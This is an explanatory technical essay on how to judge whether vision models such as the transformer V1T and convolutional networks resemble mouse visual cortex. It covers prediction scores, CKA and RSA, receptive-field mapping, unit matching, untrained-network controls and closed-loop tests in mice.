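Correlated measurements need to be scored individually as well as by the loss from removing each one, because the losses alone hide their overlap. Suppose a neuron follows the animal's arousal, and running speed and pupil size are equally noisy measures of arousal with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Each alone explains 80% of the effect, and together they explain 89%. Removing either lowers the total by only 9 percentage points, so a table showing only these losses would make both look unimportant.

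**Reporting the behavioural values used in silico**

Mapping a receptive field on a model with behavioural inputs requires choosing values for those inputs. Li and colleagues avoided the choice by mapping models trained without behaviour. The narrow fields they found are therefore those of the plain transformer, and V1T's might differ.

Setting every behavioral input to its average is convenient, but the resulting combination of values may never have occurred. If a mouse stands still 80% of the time and runs at 20 cm per second for the rest, its average speed is 4 cm per second, a speed at which it never moves. A better method is to map the output under combinations measured in real trials, for example one from a resting mouse with a small pupil and one from a running mouse with a large pupil. Pupil position also has to be the same in all the maps being compared, because the shifter moves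 all the receptive fields when pupil position changes.

The list of inputs needs checking against the code. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, corrected the description of their mouse model a year after publication. The original Methods listed running speed, pupil size and the change in pupil size as inputs to the modulation module, but one of the two versions of the model uses only running speed and pupil size. The correction doesn't affect their results, but someone repeating an in silico experiment with that version from the original description would have tried to set an input it doesn't have.

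## Whether a model unit can be compared with a neuron

A researcher who compares a model unit with a neuron may be making one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that an output of a model such as V1T predicts the responses of one recorded cell. The second is that a unit inside a network has tuning like that of cells in some part of the brain. The third is that the network computes its responses the way the cortex does.

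| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A readout output predicts a recorded neuron | Accurate predictions for that neuron on held-out images, including kinds of image absent from the training data | Errors larger than the neuron's own variability explains |
| An internal unit is tuned like cells in a brain area | Several tuning properties that match when measured in the same way in both, and a worse match in an untrained network | An equally good match in a network with random weights |
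| The network computes as the cortex does | Matching connections or intermediate steps, and matching effects when an experimenter disturbs corresponding parts | An operation that the network needs and the brain can't perform |

Li and colleagues argue that a model has to capture a neuron's nonlinear behaviour to predict its responses well, so good models can help identify the computations of the visual system. They acknowledge that the parts of a transformer have no direct biological counterpart.

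Han and colleagues are stricter, and regard a model as falsified if it needs connections or mechanisms that the brain lacks, however well it predicts. They cite a study that compared many models of face-responsive neurons in monkeys. The best predictor was a model from computer graphics that first lines up corresponding points on different faces. It isn't obvious how neurons and synapses could carry out that step, so the model's success is weak evidence about how the cortex processes faces.

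### Equal scores from different models

A prediction score only weakly constrains a receptive field, as the two models that Li and colleagues trained on images alone show. The single-trial correlation was 0.300 for the convolutional network and 0.319 for the transformer, but the blobs fitted to the convolutional network's noise maps covered about twice the area of those fitted to the transformer's. Both models' outputs represent the same neurons, so at least one model's field sizes must be wrong. Li and colleagues did not compare either model's fields with fields measured in the mice.

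Photographs make this kind of error easy to miss because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose a neuron responds to one pixel, and a model predicts it from the average of that pixel and the next. If the two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across photographs, the model's prediction has a correlation of

$$\frac{1 + 0.9}{\sqrt{2(1 + 0.9)}} \approx 0.975$$

with the correct one. At the image-only noise ceiling of about 0.48 for these recordings, using a field twice as wide would lower the score by only 0.012, which is less than the difference between Li and colleagues' two models. In white noise, where the pixels are unrelated, the correlation between the two predictions would drop to 0.71.

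An experiment on the mice could distinguish the two models. Along the direction in which they differ most, the fitted Gaussians have standard deviations of 3.0 pixels for the transformer and 5.1 pixels for the convolutional network. For a linear unit, a thin bar 6 pixels (about 19° of visual angle) from the centre of the field along that direction should produce 14% of the peak response under the transformer's fit and 50% under the convolutional network's.

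Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, found a related problem in frozen networks. They used ridge regression to predict neurons in four visual areas from 516 layers of 32 networks, including vision transformers. They then split each layer's error among the principal components of its responses to the images. If component $i$ contributes $\widetilde W_i$, the total error is

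$$E = \sum_i \widetilde W_i = R\sqrt{D}, \qquad R = \sqrt{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \widetilde W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2}$$

$R$ measures the overall size of the errors and $D$ measures how many components they are spread across. An error of 0.5 could come from 25 components that contribute 0.02 each ($R = 0.1$, $D = 25$) or from 100 that contribute 0.005 each ($R = 0.05$, $D = 100$). Canatar and colleagues found that trained networks with similar total errors had a range of combinations of $R$ and $D$. Their analysis shows that networks can reach the same score while failing on different aspects of the neurons' responses, but it doesn't identify which network is closest to the cortex.

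Prediction scores do contain some information about what a model represents. Across the eight models of mouse V1 in Lima and colleagues, better prediction was correlated with more accurate linear readouts of contrast ($r = 0.88$) and orientation ($r = 0.79$). The correlation was weaker for direction of motion ($r = 0.69$, $p = 0.06$). With only eight models, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for orientation runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. The two models that predicted the neurons almost equally well also scored nearly the same on contrast (0.908 and 0.906), but their accuracy on orientation differed by 16 percentage points, a difference that testing only contrast would have missed.

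### Using known networks in place of the brain

Nobody knows a real brain's design well enough to check whether the best-scoring model shares it. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial networks, whose designs are known, in place of the brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network and used ridge regression to predict those units' responses from six candidate networks. Three candidates were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), and a fourth, CORnet-S, was recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its outputs back into itself. The others were the transformer ViT-B/32 and MLP-Mixer, which exchanges information between image patches through fixed learned weights.

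One candidate always had the same design as the target. It was usually trained separately from a different random start, but for MLP-Mixer it had the same weights as the target. The stimuli were 3,200 images of synthetic objects. Neither network had any noise, so the test was easier than any experiment on an animal.

The model with the target's own architecture had the highest median correlation for most layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The recurrent model CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist with those scores would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. This matters because, as Han and colleagues note, earlier work used better predictions from recurrent models as part of its case for recurrence in the primate visual system.

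They also tested centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole populations without fitting a prediction for each unit. With the responses of two populations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per image and each column centred on its mean, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when images that produce similar responses in one population also do so in the other. CKA picked the right design for every target tested, although some wrong designs came close. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the units instead of a sample.

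The choice of images affected both methods. Han and colleagues measured how well a score separates the right design from the others by

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the right design's score and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, give 0.14. Photographs and object pictures separated the designs better than textures and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neurons, uses that set of textures and noise for V1 and V2. However, the set contains only 135 images, compared with at least 3,000 in the others, so the small number of images may explain part of the result.

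Han and colleagues then tested whether scores can identify a general type of design when the exact network is missing from the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of three targets. With regression, the average scores of the two types differed significantly in most layers. The exceptions were 3 of the 12 layers listed for VGG13, 6 of the 18 for ResNet34 and 1 of the 24 for ViT-L/16. But the scores of individual networks overlapped heavily, and which type scored higher could depend on the networks the experimenter chose to test.

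This is a problem for V1T because Li and colleagues compared one kind of transformer with one kind of convolutional network. V1T's higher score is good evidence that it predicts these neurons better, but little reason to think that mouse V1 performs anything like attention. The problem may be worse for V1T than in the known-network test, where the candidates were trained on photographs and only the final mapping was fitted to the target. V1T's whole core was trained on the neurons' responses, so a possibly unsuitable design had more freedom to match them.

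The most pessimistic result is that AlexNet predicted recorded neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues suggest that linear prediction scores may therefore have little more to reveal about architecture. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different images and different numbers of units, and Brain-Score normally corrects for neural noise. But they show that a model with a higher score against the brain wouldn't necessarily be closer to it in design.

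### Similar populations with differently organised tuning

CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare how two populations separate images. RSA does this by correlating the distances between stimuli in one population with those in the other. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tests whether these measures also detect how tuning is divided among the units.

The main experiment used small convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half of them had an extra training objective that made hidden neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike. This turned a population with graded tuning to several digits into distinct groups of specialists. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. The table compares the two, using 20 training runs of each.

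| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in the organisation of tuning | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

To measure how tuning is organised, the researchers treated each neuron as a point positioned according to its responses to all the stimuli, so that neurons with similar tuning lie close together. They then used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points can match those within another. In recordings, neurons from the mouse retina form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, while neurons from mouse V1 form a continuum. A network with sharply separated groups of units would therefore be organised differently from mouse V1, even if its CKA with V1 were high.

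The experiment is convincing because the researchers changed the organisation deliberately and the usual scores stayed the same. The evidence that the change matters for behaviour is weaker, because accuracy on blurred digits differed by only 3.6 percentage points and both kinds of network did badly.

The paper also reports that, in recordings from the mouse retina and V1, RSA and CKA stayed close to their maximum when computed from a random 5% of the neurons. A high score for a whole network therefore doesn't mean that most of its units have counterparts in the brain.

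To apply the method to a vision transformer, the researchers had to decide what to call a neuron. They used 2,000 units, each a single channel at a single token, and compared tokens with positions in a convolutional network and channels with its filters. The method also needs responses over time, so they either showed the transformer a sequence of frames or treated its successive layers as moments in time.

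They then chose two subsets of these units, one spread across the whole cloud and one concentrated in a few clumps, and compared each with the full set. RSA and CKA were high for both, so the scores can't distinguish between the two ways of sampling. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment because both subsets came from one transformer. The paper makes no claim about how a vision transformer organises its tuning.

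Such a claim would be hard to support with these units, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. If an experimenter rotates all the responses by a matrix $Q$, the similarities between images stay the same:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

CKA depends only on these similarities, so it stays the same even though the cloud of "neurons" changes. A measure that detects such a change is useful in a brain, where each neuron is a physical cell. In a residual stream, the same measure may detect a difference that has no effect on what the network computes.

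The researchers also selected the units by maximum activation, which probably favours outlier tokens. MLP neurons at ordinary tokens would suit this analysis better.

### What "V1-like" tuning shows

Mohan and colleagues call their networks' orientation tuning V1-like because most half-widths fall between 15° and 40°.

Many simple filters would pass this test. Take a Gabor filter, which is a striped patch that fades out like a Gaussian, and let the Gaussian's standard deviation be $s$ stripe cycles. Its half-width $h$ is approximately given by

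$$\sin\frac{h}{2} = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{8\pi^2}} \approx \frac{0.094}{s}$$

A half-width of 40° corresponds to $s = 0.27$ and one of 15° to $s = 0.72$, so the patch covers between 0.6 and 1.7 cycles at half its height. A bandwidth in the V1-like range therefore suggests that a unit behaves like a filter covering roughly one light stripe and one dark stripe. Several kinds of autoencoder also learn oriented filters from photographs, so this property does not distinguish the cortex well from other systems.

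Both widths must also be measured at the same height on the tuning curve. Some physiologists measure the half-width at half the peak, and others at about 71% of it. For a curve with a concentration $\kappa$ of 2, the first method gives 25° and the second 17°. Mohan and colleagues used each unit's tuning curve at the spatial frequency where the unit was most selective, which favours narrow curves, so the neurons' curves must be chosen the same way.

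A stronger test would compare the joint distribution of several properties, because a model could match the average of each one and still combine them in ways that no V1 cell does. Lima and colleagues measured preferred spatial frequency, the contrast that produces half the maximum response, and how much the response depends on the position of the stripes. The experimenter should also run the comparison on an untrained network.

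Mohan and colleagues extend the analogy to the whole network. In most of their transformers, the similarity score for orientation rises in early layers and falls in later ones. They compare this with the primate visual system, where orientation selectivity is weak in the retina, peaks in V1 and declines in areas that represent more abstract properties. The match is loose because the network score describes a population averaged over patches, while the biological pattern concerns the selectivity of cells. A rise followed by a fall is also easy to produce, because pixels don't represent orientation explicitly and there is little reason for the last layer of a network trained to recognise objects to be organised by orientation.

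Mohan and colleagues interpret individual networks more strongly than their data allow. Their linear model could recover orientation from all of AIMv2's layers, so the network hadn't lost orientation information. Yet they argue that AIMv2, whose score drops very early, cannot plausibly provide general-purpose visual features.

### Matching individual units and shared axes

Regression can combine thousands of units to predict one neuron, so a good score doesn't mean that any single unit resembles it. One-to-one matching is stricter because it uses only the unit whose responses have the highest correlation with the neuron's.

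Suppose one neuron responds to vertical edges, $a$, and another to red, $b$, and the two features vary independently with equal variance. A network has the units $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt 2$. Regression on these units predicts both neurons perfectly, but no single unit correlates above 0.71 with either neuron. CKA is 1, because the network's responses are a rotation of the neurons' responses. Of the three methods, only one-to-one matching detects that the network divides the information between its units differently from the neurons.

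Searching for the model unit that best matches a neuron requires held-out images, because in a large network some unit can correlate well with the neuron by chance. With 100 images, the best of 3,072 unrelated units would reach a correlation of about 0.35.

The score also needs an upper reference point, because neural noise limits how high it can go and neurons differ between mice. To get one, the experimenter should search for each neuron's best match among the cells of another mouse. If a network's units match nearly as well as the other mouse's neurons do, that is good evidence of similar tuning.

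To test whether the network and the brain share axes, the experimenter can randomly rotate the network's responses and repeat the search for matches. If the matches are just as good after the rotation, the original axes are no closer to the neurons than arbitrary ones. If the matches get worse, the axes may be shared, but sparse activity alone could also explain the drop. Many biological neurons and many MLP neurons are active for only a few images, and rotation turns rarely active units into mixtures that are active more often. Repeating the test on an untrained network with equally sparse activity would help to distinguish shared tuning from shared sparseness.

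### Untrained networks and rival architectures

Canatar and colleagues' results show why a comparison with V1 needs an untrained network as a control. Training clearly improved predictions of neurons in V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), but made only a small difference in V1. Their V1 recordings used the same 135 textures as Brain-Score, but a V1 dataset with more images gave similar results. If a linear readout from a trained transformer predicts V1 cells, that is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned anything specific to V1.

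Canatar and colleagues also investigated why early layers predict V1 better than late ones. A layer's prediction error depends on how its variance is spread over its principal components and on how well those components align with the neurons' responses. To separate these two factors, they calculated the error that would result from combining one layer's spread with another's alignment. For V1, using an early layer's spread reduced the error, while the choice of layer for the alignment mattered little. For IT, late layers predicted better because of their alignment. An early layer may therefore be the best predictor of V1 largely because its variance is spread in a way that helps regression, even if its features aren't especially close to what the neurons encode.

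Building biological structure into a model can still improve its score. In Han and colleagues' comparison on Brain-Score, most networks predicted neurons in V2, V4 and IT almost equally well, with standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.023 across networks. In V1, however, three networks clearly outperformed the rest. All three belonged to the VOneNet family, whose designers built known properties of V1 into the model. This supports using prediction as evidence of resemblance, since the models built to resemble V1 predicted it best. But a model that predicts V1 well may not resemble it, because another design might reach the same score by different means.

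Researchers comparing architectures should train them on the same data, tune their settings to a comparable degree, and test several networks of each type. A finding that holds for every transformer tested and for none of the alternatives would be much more informative than one network outperforming another.

### Testing model predictions in animals

Held-out photographs are usually similar to the training photographs, so different models can make similar predictions for them. An experimenter can make a harder test by using the model to design new stimuli and showing them to the animal. In a closed-loop experiment, this goes as follows:

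1. Record neurons while the animal sees many images or movies.
2. Fit a model to the responses.
3. Search for stimuli that the model predicts will strongly excite or suppress a particular neuron.
4. Find the same neuron again and show it those stimuli.
5. Compare its responses with the predictions, and with its responses to control stimuli of similar contrast.

Stimuli designed for other neurons are useful controls. If an image designed for one neuron excites all the others too, it may contain something that drives V1 neurons in general, such as high contrast.

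Han and colleagues cite *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), as an example of what accurate models make possible even when their internal design is uncertain. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes a later experiment in mice, where networks predicted the images that would best activate individual cells in the visual cortex. Stanford researchers led the recordings, which confirmed the predicted properties.

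Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues used this approach in *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex* to study the surround, the part of the image around a neuron's receptive field. A V1 neuron responds to a stimulus in its receptive field, but the surround can strengthen or weaken that response. Classical experiments with gratings found that a surround with the same orientation as the centre suppresses the response more than one at right angles to it.

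Fu and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural images. For each neuron's optimal centre stimulus, they generated surrounds that the networks predicted would increase or decrease the response, and experiments in mice confirmed the predictions. The surrounds that increased responses looked like natural continuations of the centre, while the suppressive ones did not. The same approach gave similar results in macaque V1.

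The models also predicted the responses to gratings accurately, so this result doesn't contradict the grating experiments, even though stripes of the same orientation also continue the pattern in the centre. Gratings are a narrow set of stimuli, and the rule found with them doesn't extend to natural surrounds. Neither the classical experiments alone nor a test on held-out photographs alone would have shown this.

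*Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli* extends the method to movement with ViV1T, the transformer trained on natural movies. Bryan Li, first author on the V1T paper, explained the choice of a transformer in an abstract for a University of Edinburgh workshop. Convolutional networks have localised receptive fields and share weights across the image, which makes it harder for them to relate distant places and moments. A transformer can learn these relations through attention.

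ViV1T reproduced several known properties of V1, including selectivity for orientation and direction of motion and the influence of surrounds. It then made new predictions about surrounds:

- Natural and model-generated surrounds produce a wider range of effects than gratings.
- Moving surrounds change the response to the centre more than still ones do.
- In some neurons, a surround that suppresses the response at high contrast excites it at low contrast.

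The model also generated moving stimuli that it predicted would drive V1 neurons most strongly. The researchers confirmed these predictions in mice using what they call semi-closed-loop recordings.

The prediction about contrast is the most demanding because it requires the surround's effect to change sign within the same neuron. Noise alone can produce such reversals. If a surround had no effect on a neuron at either contrast, noisy measurements would still show suppression at high contrast and excitation at low contrast a quarter of the time. Experimenters can address this problem by using the model to predict which neurons will switch before the new recording, then checking whether those neurons switch more often than the ones predicted not to.

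These experiments are much better evidence for the model's outputs than a high score on similar movies, and they justify using the model to search for stimuli nobody would have thought to try. They don't show that V1 uses attention, since Fu and colleagues' convolutional networks also made successful predictions about surrounds.

Han and colleagues suggest that interactions between widely separated parts of a stimulus could distinguish networks with local connections from densely connected ones. To apply this to surrounds, an experimenter would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same neurons, then search for the centre and surround on which their predictions differ most. Because the predictions differ, the mouse's neural responses to these stimuli would count against at least one of the models. Canatar and colleagues mention earlier work that generated such "controversial"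 stimuli for pairs of models.

Even a model that made the best predictions in every such comparison might use a different mechanism from the brain's. In mouse V1, the effect of a surround depends partly on two kinds of inhibitory neuron. When centre and surround are similar, cells that contain the protein somatostatin suppress the excitatory neurons. When they differ, cells that contain vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) inhibit the somatostatin cells, which releases the excitatory neurons from suppression. ViV1T has no explicit feedback and no separate units for these cell types, so although it can predict how a neuron responds to a new surround, it can't predict what happens when an experimenter silences the VIP cells.
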